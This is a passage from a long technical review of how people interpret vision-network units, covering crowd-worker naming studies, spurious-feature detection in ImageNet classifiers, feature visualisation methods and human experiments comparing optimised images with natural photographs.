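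| Scuba diver, 1588 | easy | tube or human; glowing faces; black; monkey-like; square face | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Sea cucumber, 28 | easy | spots; rainbow; tubular sea creature; Tube; Tubular organism belly | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| White shark, 691 | difficult | structure; high contrast lines; Psychedelic colors; triangle | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Hermit crab, 1211 | difficult | creature body; Shells; protruded or snug-fitting; video game; hard shell | 0.17 | 0.38 |
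| Goldfinch, 788 | difficult | flying yellow being; rock; yellow spot; circular feathered body | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Rock beauty (a reef fish), 1348 | difficult | edge; cave; nan; arrow shaped; rectangle | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Pole, 1107 | difficult | long wooden beam; cube shapes; cells; rainbow hued circle; long pillars | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Average agreement on the long descriptions is about 0.42 for both easy and difficult features. On the short ones it is 0.24 for the easy features and 0.21 for the difficult ones. Ten examples picked by the researchers are weak evidence about 1,200 visualisations, and ease and agreement could well be linked in the full data. But the examples do show that ease and agreement don't always go together. Workers found the spider unit easy, yet one wrote "shoes" and another "exotic arachnid". The rock beauty unit was difficult but has the second-highest agreement on long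 descriptions.

This may be because workers rated how easy it was to describe what they saw, which is often easier than working out what the unit responds to. The malinois answers all sensibly describe a dog's head, but black fur, eyes and fur of any colour are three different features. How easily workers could describe the pictures doesn't show which of these the unit responds to.

High agreement can have the same cause. All five answers for the greenhouse unit mention plants or flowers, and this unit has the highest scores in the table. Greenhouses are full of plants, so the workers would probably have given these answers whether the unit responded to leaves, to green or to fine, irregular texture. Singla and Nushi's group noticed that agreement tended to be higher, at 0.45 or above, when the pictures contained fewer objects and those objects stood out. That is encouraging if the unit responds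 to the prominent object, but agreement would rise in the same way if workers simply named that object.

The appendix gives the scuba diver score as exactly 0.0, which is odd because two of the five answers mention a face and should have a clearly positive cosine. The average could be zero only if negative values elsewhere cancelled that one exactly. A calculation error seems more likely, perhaps because a word such as "monkey-like" had no vector and the program recorded a zero for the whole set. Without this unit, the average short agreement for the easy features would be 0.30 instead of 0.24. The "nan" among the rock beauty answers also looks like a computing artefact, since many programs use it to mark a missing value.

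Researchers still ask for ratings without a known answer. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students judged whether features were interpretable by answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". A student could answer "Yes" with a wrong name in mind. In the user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants first looked for the concept behind a unit and then estimated how active the unit would be in each part of ten pictures, half of them random. A wrong name should lead to poor estimates. But the study covered only two units, both from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active directions out of many). Participants took 25 minutes on average to do both, so one set of answers for 1,200 units would take 250 hours at that pace.

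### Answers that describe the display

The four printed answers for the white shark unit are "structure", "high contrast lines", "Psychedelic colors" and "triangle". A triangle could be a fin or a tooth. "Psychedelic colors" is harder to connect with photographs of a grey fish in blue water. It fits a feature attack image much better, because gradient ascent often produces vivid colours that were not in the photograph. The worker who gave that answer may therefore have described the optimised image rather than the feature it was supposed to reveal.

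This is an inference, since the worker's reasons are unknown. Similar words appear elsewhere in the table: "glowing faces" for the scuba diver unit, "rainbow" for the sea cucumber and "rainbow hued circle" for the pole. The last may describe the heatmap overlay, which was meant to point to the feature, rather than the feature attack. Heatmap blobs are round and usually run from blue through green and yellow to red.

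The unit could also respond to strong colours, in which case "Psychedelic colors" would be a good name. Testing unit 691 on new photographs could show whether it does, but the crowd study had no such step. The name would gain support if a brightly painted wall or a patterned carpet excited the unit. If only pictures with dark triangles against a plain background did so, the colours would be a by-product of the optimisation.

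Answers like these matter because they can count as successful descriptions. A worker who writes "rainbow" has named something plainly visible and might honestly rate the task as easy. If several workers give the same answer, their agreement will also be high. The risk should be lower with photographs alone, which have no artificial colours to describe, though workers could still name a prominent object that the unit ignores.

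All of these pictures came from a robust network, for which feature attacks should be clearest. Singla and Nushi's group also compared visualisations of robust and standard units for the five classes with the most errors in a standard model. They judged the robust ones significantly more interpretable. They left a study with other people to future work, so it is not known how often other people could describe the standard units.

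### Fourteen practitioners

Crowd workers had no use for the names they wrote. Singla and Nushi's group also ran sessions with 14 people who build or study machine-learning systems: five engineers, four researchers, three data scientists and two applied scientists. Nine of them had more than five years' experience. Each participant looked at features connected with a classifier's errors in two groups of photographs. To help participants get started, the first group had features that crowd workers had found easy to describe. The second was chosen at random from the 120 groups in the crowd study.

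Ten of the 14 participants could describe the features in both groups. The easy first group can't fully explain this, because the same ten also succeeded with the random group, though practice on the first group may have helped. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 45% to 88%. As in the crowd study, nobody had true names to compare the descriptions with.

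The other four encountered features that combined two concepts, such as sky and wires, or could not relate a feature's appearance to its activation. Relating the two is hard because the method reports failures as activation thresholds. On photographs labelled "cougar", for example, the error rate rises by 26 percentage points, to 61%, when unit 1469 has a value below 0.64. An engineer who named the feature correctly still wouldn't know how much of the attribute corresponds to 0.64. The three panels also show pictures in which the unit is highly active, rather than the low-activation pictures this rule concerns.

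Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, partly addressed this problem by also looking at the photographs that activate a unit least. In a hair-colour classifier, they found units whose heatmaps covered faces instead of hair. The people in the most activating images appeared to be of one race and those in the least activating images of another, so the researchers suspected a link between skin colour and predicted hair colour. This contrast is more direct evidence for the role of skin colour than a highlighted face could be, although the two sets of images could also differ in other ways.

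### Main object, separate object or background

For Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi wanted to sort units into core and spurious, so they didn't need names. They asked workers whether a unit's focus was on the main object, a separate object or the background. They covered 232 classes with five units per class, or 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority called 160 pairs spurious and the other 1,000 core.

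The workers' reasons show that this question is much easier. For a unit connected with the ruffed grouse, a game bird, all five workers chose "main object". Two mentioned feathers, one the wing and one the bird, while the fifth noted that all the red parts lay within the object. They could agree without settling on a name because the feathers, the wing and the bird are all part of the main object. Something similar happens in later matching tests. *Capability $\neq$ Interpretability* (2026) points out that people can sometimes pick the matching picture without being able to say what the feature is.

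Workers also had only about 45 seconds per task, based on their pay of 10 cents per task and about $8 an hour. In that time they had to look at 15 pictures and a description of the class, choose an answer, rate their confidence and write a reason. Singla and Feizi admitted only workers with a good record and rejected short or generic reasons. Even so, a worker who always chose "main object" would have matched the majority on 1,000 of the 1,160 pairs, or 86%. The 160 spurious verdicts are more informative, because workers had to notice something other than the named object.

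In their written reasons, workers used the word "highlighted", the form's term for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", its term for the feature attacks, only 29 times. Singla and Feizi conclude that workers used heatmaps far more. The workers probably did, but they were following the form's instructions. The question was about the red region in the heatmaps, and the instructions let workers ignore the amplified pictures unless that region overlapped several objects. The counts therefore can't show which picture is more informative, and they don't contradict the crowd study, in which workers found the feature attack useful in half of their answers.

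The form also gave cougar and wires as an example of such an overlap and stated that wires are not part of a cougar. Workers who were later shown the cougar photograph, or one like it, had already seen the intended answer. Such examples are a normal way to explain a task, but they make the study a poor test of whether people can identify the wires on their own.

Singla and Feizi report that 205 workers completed 5.66 tasks each on average, which can't be right. That makes 1,160 answers, or one per pair, but the published examples show five workers per pair, which would require 5,800 answers. They probably calculated the average from the number of pairs instead of the number of answers, in which case each worker completed about 28 tasks.

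### From 1,160 pairs to 5,000

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) asked workers the same question about the remaining 768 ImageNet classes. This added 3,840 pairs, and workers judged 468 of them spurious. Of the 5,000 pairs in the full set, 4,370 are core and 630 are spurious. The spurious pairs are spread over 357 classes, and for 15 of these classes all five units were spurious.

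They also repeated the check on whether a unit's heatmaps stay on the same attribute, using the top 260 images of a class (a fifth of the typical total) instead of the top 65. Workers saw 15 of the 260 in three panels of five, including the five with the lowest values. Workers marked any heatmap that looked different from at least three others in its panel, then judged whether all three panels showed the same attribute.

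In the wider check, 4,763 of 5,000 pairs passed, which is again 95%. But this figure combines 96.5% for core pairs with 86.8% for spurious ones, and the original 95% was for spurious pairs only. The rate for spurious pairs was therefore about eight points lower in the wider check. The photographs may explain part of the drop. An animal's head appears in most pictures of the animal, but a particular flower or fence may appear in only a few dozen. By the 260th image it could be missing, and the heatmap would have to highlight something else.

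The two papers that report this check give different pass marks for it. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi write that a majority of the five workers had to answer "same". Wang and Moayeri's group describe a stricter rule, in which at least four had to answer "same" and at least four had to avoid marking every heatmap as different. Both give the same count of 4,763, so one description must be wrong or loosely worded. The result would be stronger under the four-of-five rule, because a three-to-two vote leaves considerable doubt.

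*Spuriosity Rankings* includes such a vote from the core-or-spurious study, on unit 389 for the class Alpine ibex, a wild goat that lives in high mountains. Five workers saw the photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks, and they disagreed about whether the focus was on the animal or the rock behind it. Two chose "main object", and one of them said the focus was on the ibex's leg and head. Two chose "background" and one chose "separate object", so the unit counts as spurious by three votes to two. Two of the three in the majority named the mountain, each with the highest confidence rating.

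Looking at other classes is a better way to settle this than adding a sixth vote. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi show a unit, probably the same one, that is also among the five most important for the classes mountain, valley and volcano. Workers judged it core for those three and spurious for Alpine ibex, marmot and ski. Photographs of volcanoes rarely contain ibexes, so a unit that detected ibexes would rarely be active on them. "Mountain" is therefore a much better name than "ibex", though "rock texture" or "jagged skyline" would also fit all six classes.

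## Whether to start the optimisation from a photograph

When a feature attack starts from a photograph of an ibex on a mountain, both the ibex and the mountain usually remain visible after the optimisation. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) object that such an image looks so much like the original photograph that it "adds less new information". For example, if a photograph already contains wires and the attack makes them bolder, the result does not show whether the optimiser would have drawn wires starting from a blank image.

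Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful spurious features, meaning attributes that alone make a classifier predict a class even when the class object is absent. A bird feeder is harmful in this sense if a classifier labels a photograph of an empty feeder "hummingbird". Their method starts the optimisation from a plain grey image instead of a photograph, and it uses combinations of units instead of single units.

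### Components of a class

The same unit can count as core for one class and spurious for another, as the mountain unit did. Singla and Feizi's rule of taking the five units with the largest average contribution also tends to pick near-duplicates. For the class "badger", three of the five units responded most strongly to the same five images.

Neuhaus and colleagues start from the same contributions, $\psi_j(x) = w^c_j\, r_j(x)$ for unit $j$ and class $c$. They collect all 2,048 in a vector $\psi(x)$ and subtract the average vector $\bar\psi$ of the class's training images. Principal component analysis then finds the direction $v_1$ in which these vectors vary most, the direction $v_2$ at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Component $l$ adds

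$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\;\big(v_l\cdot(\psi(x)-\bar\psi)\big)$$

to the class score. The second factor is the photograph's position along the direction, and the first converts that position into class score. All the $\alpha_l$ together, plus a constant, equal the class score exactly.

In an example with two units, the directions are $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, and a photograph's contributions exceed the average by $(2, 1)$. The photograph's position along $v_1$ is 2.2 and the entries of $v_1$ sum to 1.4, so the first component adds 2.2 × 1.4 = 3.08. Its position along $v_2$ is −0.4 and the entries of $v_2$ sum to 0.2, so the second component adds −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08. The total is still 2 + 1 = 3, but it now comes almost entirely from the first component.

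Ranking by variance brings out attributes that only some of the photographs contain. A bird feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images. If an attribute adds $a$ to the score when present and nothing otherwise, the feeder contributes an average of $0.15a$ with a standard deviation of $0.36a$, while a head visible in 95% of images would contribute an average of $0.95a$ with a standard deviation of $0.22a$. Ranking by variance therefore places the feeder above the head, even though the head contributes more on average. The drawback is that an attribute present at equal strength in every photograph of a class adds only to the constant, so no component can reveal it.

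### An image made from grey

For each component, the optimiser begins with an image $g$ in which every colour value is 0.5, and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 30}\;\alpha_l(g+\delta)$$

in 200 steps. The network is again a robust ResNet-50. Unlike the budget of 500 in the earlier feature attacks, this limit has an effect. A black or white image lies about 194 from grey, so a budget of 30 lets each colour value move by only about 20 levels out of 255 if the change is even. Alternatively, the optimiser could draw in full contrast on about 2.4% of the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues chose a small budget to avoid the exaggerated patterns of feature attacks.

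They made images for the 128 components with the most variance in each class, then kept the ten whose images the robust model assigned to that class with the highest probability. The optimiser had increased only the component, which is one part of the class score, so a high probability suggests that the component alone can make the model predict the class. For example, the image for the feeder component shows a feeder and no bird, but the model gave "hummingbird" a probability of 1.00.

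A machine-learning researcher then looked at the ten components of each class. For each component, the researcher saw the optimised image, the five training images with the highest values of $\alpha_l$, and Grad-CAM heatmaps of the component on all six. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the optimised image mainly showed an object outside the class, the five photographs consistently showed the same object, and the heatmaps mostly missed the class object. A second person checked the 337 marked components and removed 15. The accepted version by Neuhaus and colleagues gives the number of classes containing the remaining 322 as 230, while the 2022 version gives 233.

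The optimised image had a much larger role here than in Salient ImageNet, whose workers could ignore the feature attacks unless the heatmaps were unclear. But the first labeller took only about 45 seconds per class, or 4.5 seconds per component. That is enough time to notice a feeder, but hardly enough to consider what else in the picture might activate the component. The second labeller didn't look for spurious components that the first had missed.

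The published comparison also can't isolate the benefit of starting from grey. For the class "koala", one grey-start image shows prominent leaves, while the feature attacks resemble the photographs they started from. But the two sets of images come from different robust networks, and the grey-start images depict components while the feature attacks depict units. A unit that doesn't respond to leaves would produce no leaves from any starting image. A fairer test would optimise two images for the same component, one starting from grey and the other from a photograph of a koala.

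### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

To test reliance on a spurious attribute, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the attribute but not the class object. They sorted the 9 million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by the value of the component and checked the top 625 that the robust model assigned to the class. They kept a picture only if it lacked the class object and three standard classifiers also predicted the class. This left 77 pictures for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", whose spurious attribute is graffiti.

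In ten published pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, the robust model's probability for "hummingbird" ranges from 0.78 to 0.94. Two show bees on the feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. One picture has a probability of 0.94 and a component value of 5.7. Because of the softmax, subtracting 5.7 from a class score divides the odds of the class by $e^{5.7}$, or about 300. Without this component, the odds would fall from about 16 to 1 to about 1 to 19, and the probability would fall to about 0.05.

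This search can't show how often feeders mislead a classifier, because it kept only the pictures that did. For a smaller check, the researchers collected ten pictures for each of three classes without using a model to choose them. They ran the robust classifier on these pictures twice, the second time setting the positive contributions of the spurious components to zero.

| Class | Attribute in the pictures | Predicted as the class | After removal | Mean probability | After removal |
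|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | bird feeder | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola | buildings and canal | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole | US flag | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Thirty pictures are too few to estimate a precise rate, but this is the study's most direct evidence of reliance on the spurious components. The pictures were ordinary photographs and the intervention changed only those components, so the result links them to the wrong answers without depending on anyone's interpretation of the optimised images.

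The name "bird feeder" fits the component less well. Many of the OpenImages pictures with high values for this component showed red flowers and no feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues explain that OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders and that the optimised image also has features of red flowers, which parts of the feeders imitate. After the removal, the classifier changed its answer for one feeder picture to "red wine" and for another to "lipstick", which suggests that the colour matters. Starting from grey separated the feeder from the bird but not from red flowers. Sorting new photographs by the component's value revealed that ambiguity more clearly.

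For a larger benchmark, Spurious ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues selected 100 of the features and 75 pictures for each. They relaxed the filter, so only two of the four classifiers had to predict the class. They then measured how often a classifier gives a higher class probability to a real example of the class than to one of these pictures. The average was 0.630 for their robust model, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For "flagpole" it was only 0.279, so a flag without a pole usually got a higher probability than a real flagpole. The pictures were chosen using the robust model's components, which puts that model at a disadvantage. ConvNeXt-L, a standard network that was not used to choose them, scored 0.803, and 0.910 when it was first trained on a larger set of ImageNet classes.

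A model can score high and still have a fault, because the score compares only the order of the probabilities. The better-trained ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for "quill" but still gave that label to most pictures of handwriting without a quill. The share is 71% in the researchers' text and 76% in a caption, but 83% (62 of 75) when counted from the predictions they print for each picture.

### What noise cannot show

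Neuhaus and colleagues also criticise Singla and Feizi's noise test. They write that the noise made no significant difference to classification, but this doesn't fit the large losses for "drake". Their better point is that noise on the water around a drake can show that the classifier needs the water when the bird is present, but not that water alone is enough for "drake".

Suppose a classifier predicts a class when the evidence for it reaches a threshold, and the object supplies 4 points of evidence and the background 3. If the threshold is 6, corrupting the background changes the prediction, but the background alone would not trigger the class, so only the noise test would detect the fault. If the threshold is 3, corrupting the background does not change the prediction because the object is sufficient. The background alone would also trigger the class, and only the empty-feeder test would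 detect that fault.

Covering the object is another way to test the background, but a mask that follows the object's outline preserves its shape, and a rectangular mask can hide much of the scene. Real photographs avoid both problems, but they contain other attributes too, as the red flowers did.

### Keeping the photograph

Starting from grey gives one image per component, which can't explain why a classifier made a mistake on a particular photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method for that purpose. It starts from the photograph $x$ and searches for an altered image $x'$ that maximises

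$$r_j(\tau(x')) - \lambda\,\big\|h(\tau(x')) - h(\tau(x))\big\|.$$

The first term is the value of the chosen feature, which can be a unit, a class score or a direction. The second term, a regulariser, penalises moving away from the photograph. Here $h$ gives the activations of an early layer, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. Each step averages the result over 16 such crops.

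Measuring the distance in an early layer avoids a problem with measuring it in pixels. For example, one plain image could have the value 0.48, another 0.52, and a third image stripes of both values. In pixel distance, the stripes are only 0.71 times as far from either plain image as the plain images are from each other. A person would probably see the two plain images as nearly identical and the stripes as different, and early layers respond similarly because they detect edges. With a pixel penalty, the optimiser can therefore cover the background with faint patterns with only a small increase in the penalty.

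With $\lambda$ at zero, strange shapes spread over the whole image. If $\lambda$ is too high, nothing visible changes. Between these extremes, the method gives readable images even for InceptionV1, a standard network. This is an advantage over the earlier methods because the image depicts the classifier under study instead of a robust substitute.

*Feature Accentuation* includes an example in which a classifier labelled a barber shop as a truck. The altered photograph suggested that a wrinkled curtain had passed for the truck's side. An image of "truck" optimised from a grey image would probably show parts of a truck and give no hint of the curtain. In another example, orange-tipped arrows and their grey shafts apparently passed for the handle and blade of a chainsaw. These readings are still guesses, and confirming the first would require covering the curtain and running the classifier again.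 In a two-choice test, people who had seen accentuated images picked the right picture only 58.4% of the time.

The researchers also checked whether the network processes the new images as it does natural ones. Across its layers, an accentuated image correlated more strongly with photographs of its class than those photographs did with each other. This is reassuring, but any typical example would do the same. If two photographs share half of their variance, their correlation is 0.5, while an image with only the shared part would correlate with each at 0.71. The result shows that the images are typical for the network, but not that a viewer will name the right feature.

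### Realism can mislead

An optimiser can also add something that the network never detected in the photograph. When the researchers started from a picture of an iguana and raised the class scores that the picture suppressed most, including "school bus", the iguana took on features of a bus. *Feature Accentuation* warns that a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the original. Conversely, a photograph that already excites a feature as much as possible wouldn't change.

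Their remedy is to show the changes only where a heatmap of the original photograph is high compared with heatmaps of many other photographs. This avoids rescaling each heatmap separately, which makes every unit's map red somewhere. In the iguana photograph, the bus features should mostly disappear. But the mask can't settle cases like the cougar behind wires, because the cougar and the wires are both in the highlighted area.

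*Feature Accentuation* also acknowledges in its limitations section that finding spurious features may require images that depart from the original, which the penalty discourages. For example, an accentuated photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder would keep the bird, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the model responds to the feeder alone. The image made from grey has no bird, so a viewer can tell, but it looks stranger and lacks the garden, distance and lighting that help a person recognise a feeder. Raising $\lambda$ keeps more of this context but also makes it harder to separate the feeder's effect from the bird's.

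Recent methods differ on this. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, favours making as few assumptions about the image as possible, to minimise bias in the result. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead guides the optimiser with feature statistics from real images, which reduces artefacts and repeated patterns. However, when the target is an object, these statistics may also bring back other objects that usually appear with it in photographs. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise to depict the features of a sparse autoencoder.

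Running the optimisation from several starting points can help to show which parts of an image come from the feature and which come from the start. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies optimisation to sparse autoencoder features in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. One feature produced a human figure from different random starts at two of the three stages where it was most active, and dataset examples also contained human figures. At the third stage it produced only plain images, so a single image could have missed the figure. A detail that appeared from only one start would be weaker evidence of what the feature responds to.

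### Searching far away, then returning to photographs

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, keep the images realistic without holding them close to a starting photograph. They study vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and look for pictures in which a model reports an object that isn't there. The optimiser adjusts the input $C$ of an image generator, whose output is $q(C)$, to minimise

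$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{Yes}\mid q(C)) \;-\; \log\big(1-p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object}\mid q(C))\big).$$

The first term rewards a "yes" to the question of whether the object is visible. The second penalises images in which a separate detector finds the object, so the optimiser can't succeed by drawing it. The generator makes the result more likely to look like a photograph.

The search starts from 50 text prompts per object, written by a language model, and its images often end up far from those prompts. Augustin and colleagues use the images to find similar real photographs, which they keep if the model outputs "yes" and the detector doesn't find the object. For PaliGemma, this produced 3,895 groups of misleading photographs across 380 objects, compared with 1,892 from searching with the prompts alone. Part of the increase may come from searching with images instead of text, not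 from the optimisation.

The groups found from the prompts were easy to explain, such as mountainsides for the ptarmigan, a mountain bird. The optimised images led to less obvious groups, including photographs of beads in which PaliGemma reported a leopard. Augustin and colleagues point out that "leopard beads" exist, but the beads in these photographs don't have the leopard pattern. The photographs are real, so the error isn't limited to generated images, but its cause is still a guess.

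In neuroscience experiments, starting from a photograph provides a control, because the altered image shares most of the photograph's content. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes experiments in which a network trained to predict a macaque neuron's responses alters seed images to drive the neuron to chosen levels of activity. If the neuron responds as predicted, the altered feature is more likely to be something that drives the neuron than a mere correlate.

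## Optimised images compared with ordinary photographs

A viewer can also learn about a unit by looking at the photographs that activate it most, which require no optimisation. Optimised images are worth producing only if viewers learn more with them than from these photographs alone. The crowd study of 1,200 features couldn't show whether they do, because every worker saw both. Later experiments tested different kinds of image in separate trials or on separate groups of people, and scored the answers as right or wrong.

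The optimised images in these experiments start from random noise, so the results apply only indirectly to feature attacks, which start from a photograph.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) studied Inception V1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet. Each unit was one channel averaged over its positions, as in ResNet-50, but the units came from nine stages of the network rather than only the penultimate layer. The researchers drew 36 units at random and added nine that looked easy to interpret. They made the optimised images with Chris Olah and colleagues' popular 2017 method.

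Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took the test in a darkened room. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs in the middle of the screen, one that gave the unit a high value and one that gave it a very low value. Nine reference images on one side showed what raised the unit's value, and nine on the other side showed what lowered it. The participant had to pick the middle photograph that gave the high value.

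In one trial with optimised references, one of the middle photographs showed a frog. The images that raised the unit's value contained eyes and earthy colours, and those that lowered it contained eyes and shapes like limbs, so the frog resembled both sets. The participant gave their answer and their confidence in it by clicking a number from 1 to 3, and a green frame then marked the frog as correct. For this unit, eight of the ten participants answered correctly with optimised references, and nine did with photographs.

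Across all units, participants were right in 82% of trials with optimised reference images and 92% with photographs. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Optimised images therefore helped a good deal, but participants made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. They were also less confident with optimised images, and their correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer.

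Some units differed greatly from one another, which the average does not show. For one unit, only four of the ten participants were right with optimised images, while nine were right with photographs. For another it was the other way round. Ten answers per unit are too few to say much about either, but optimised images may be the better choice for some units.

A second experiment used 80 units and had 23 participants. Thirteen of them had no background in the subject, and they did about as well as the experts. With nine references on each side, participants scored 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. With only one reference, an image that excited the unit, the scores fell to 64% and 73%. Scores were also higher with photographs in the other two arrangements, which had one reference on each side or nine exciting references alone.

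### Covering part of a photograph

Someone who knows what excites a unit should be able to predict how hiding part of an image changes the unit's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 18 units of the same network. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90 by 90 pixel square covering part of it. A computer placed one square where it lowered the unit's value most and the other where it lowered the value least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

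Five groups of 50 online workers differed in the references they saw. One group saw nine optimised images, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture of both. The fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, and the fifth saw no references.

The group without references was right in 60% of trials. The group with optimised images scored 67%, and the other three groups scored 66% or 67%. Zimmermann and colleagues found that all four kinds of reference improved accuracy significantly, but found no significant difference among the four. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

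The 60% baseline is above chance because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, was right 63% of the time without any references. Optimised images closed about a sixth of the 40-point gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

Each square also covered 16% of the picture. On the photograph of the cougar behind wires, a square that size would probably hide both fur and wires, so the task could not have shown whether a participant knew which of them excited the unit. The task is better suited to attributes that are far apart, such as an animal and the sky.

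### Nine networks and harder trials

Inception V1 dates from 2014, and later networks might have units that are easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it may pack fewer features into each one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-choice task with nine networks. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 answers per unit for each kind of reference.

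With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception V1, and people scored slightly lower on the latest designs. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no clear relation to these scores.

Photographs helped people more than optimised images did for all seven networks on which the researchers tested both. They left out optimised images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. The robust ResNet-50 is the most relevant network here because feature attacks also use robust networks. Optimised images helped people substantially more with it than with an ordinary ResNet-50, which supports the choice of robust models, but photographs that activated its units were still far more helpful.

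People were also poor judges of their own answers when they used optimised images. Zimmermann and colleagues found that confident answers were correct more often than unsure ones for almost all the networks when people used photographs, but for two networks at most when they used optimised images.

The middle photographs in these trials came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two networks, the researchers also tried less extreme ones, taking the exciting photograph from the 99th percentile, where almost 13,000 of the 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures still excite the unit more. The references stayed the same. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and fell close to 50% when they were optimised images.

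This is a serious problem for naming features, because a good name should also fit photographs that excite the unit less than the top few do. People shown optimised images could barely predict the unit's response even to photographs in the top 1%.

### Right answers by elimination

Participants can answer the two-choice task by elimination, without knowing what excites the unit. If the references that lower a unit's value show corn, and one of the two middle photographs also shows corn, a participant can choose the other photograph. Some participants had told Borowski and colleagues that they worked this way, so the second experiment included trials without the low-value references.

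In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much the shortcut could contribute, using two networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the low-value references but replaced the exciting ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about what excites the unit. If participants could succeed only by understanding what excites a unit, they should have scored 50%.

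| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the control experiment | 62 | 46 |
| Answers | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |
| Score with informative references in 2023 | 83% | 80% |
| Difference, in points | 23 | 26.4 |

Both control scores are above 50%, and elimination helped more with ResNet-50. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 was ahead by three points. After subtracting the control scores, Colin and colleagues put ViT-B/32 ahead, with 27 points against 23. (The rounded scores in the table give 26.4, so they probably used a more exact figure.)

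The reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. Suppose participants understand a share $u$ of the units and always answer correctly for those. For the rest they do as well as people did in the control experiment, with a score of $b$. The total score is then

$$s = u + (1-u)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

For ResNet-50 this gives 0.23/0.40, or 57.5%. For ViT-B/32 it gives 0.264/0.464, or 56.9%. On this correction the two networks are practically tied.

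The new ranking is uncertain even after subtraction. ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 7.1 if every answer is treated as independent. The real interval is probably wider, because answers about the same unit tend to be similar. The old ranking was also uncertain, since the difference was smaller than the 10 points that Zimmermann's group had decided in advance would matter in practice. The control experiment is good evidence that raw scores can't rank these networks, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

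Only two of the nine networks have a measured baseline, and those two differ by more than six points. This weakens comparisons between networks, such as the claim that the latest designs are harder to interpret than Inception V1. The broader finding that scale doesn't help is less affected, because the baselines would have to differ by much more than six points to hide a large benefit. The scores of about 80% also overstate how well people understood the units, because 50% is too low a baseline.

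Comparisons within one network are more reliable, though not completely. When Borowski's group used optimised images, the low-value references were optimised images too. Those may be harder to match with a photograph of corn than another photograph would be, so elimination could have added to the advantage of photographs. But participants also did better with photographs when they saw a single exciting reference and couldn't use elimination. Photographs led by 9 points in those trials and by 19 with nine references on each side. Their advantage therefore doesn't depend on elimination, though elimination may account for some of the larger lead.

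The experiment with covered squares avoids the problem because it had no low-value references and measured its own baseline. The sharp fall in scores on harder trials may be partly because people lost the shortcut, since the low-value photograph also became less extreme. If so, people understood less on the easy trials than their scores suggested.

Knowing what lowers a unit's value is also knowledge about the unit, but it doesn't identify what excites it. Borowski's group measured units before the ReLU, which discards most information about how far below zero a value lies. Colin's group replaced the two-choice task with pointing and describing in their main study of current models.

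### Different routes through the network

People may find optimised images less helpful than photographs because they look strange. If so, better-looking images would solve the problem. But the network may also process the two kinds of image differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this second possibility with Inception V1 in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They used the units of its last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so the right answer is clear.

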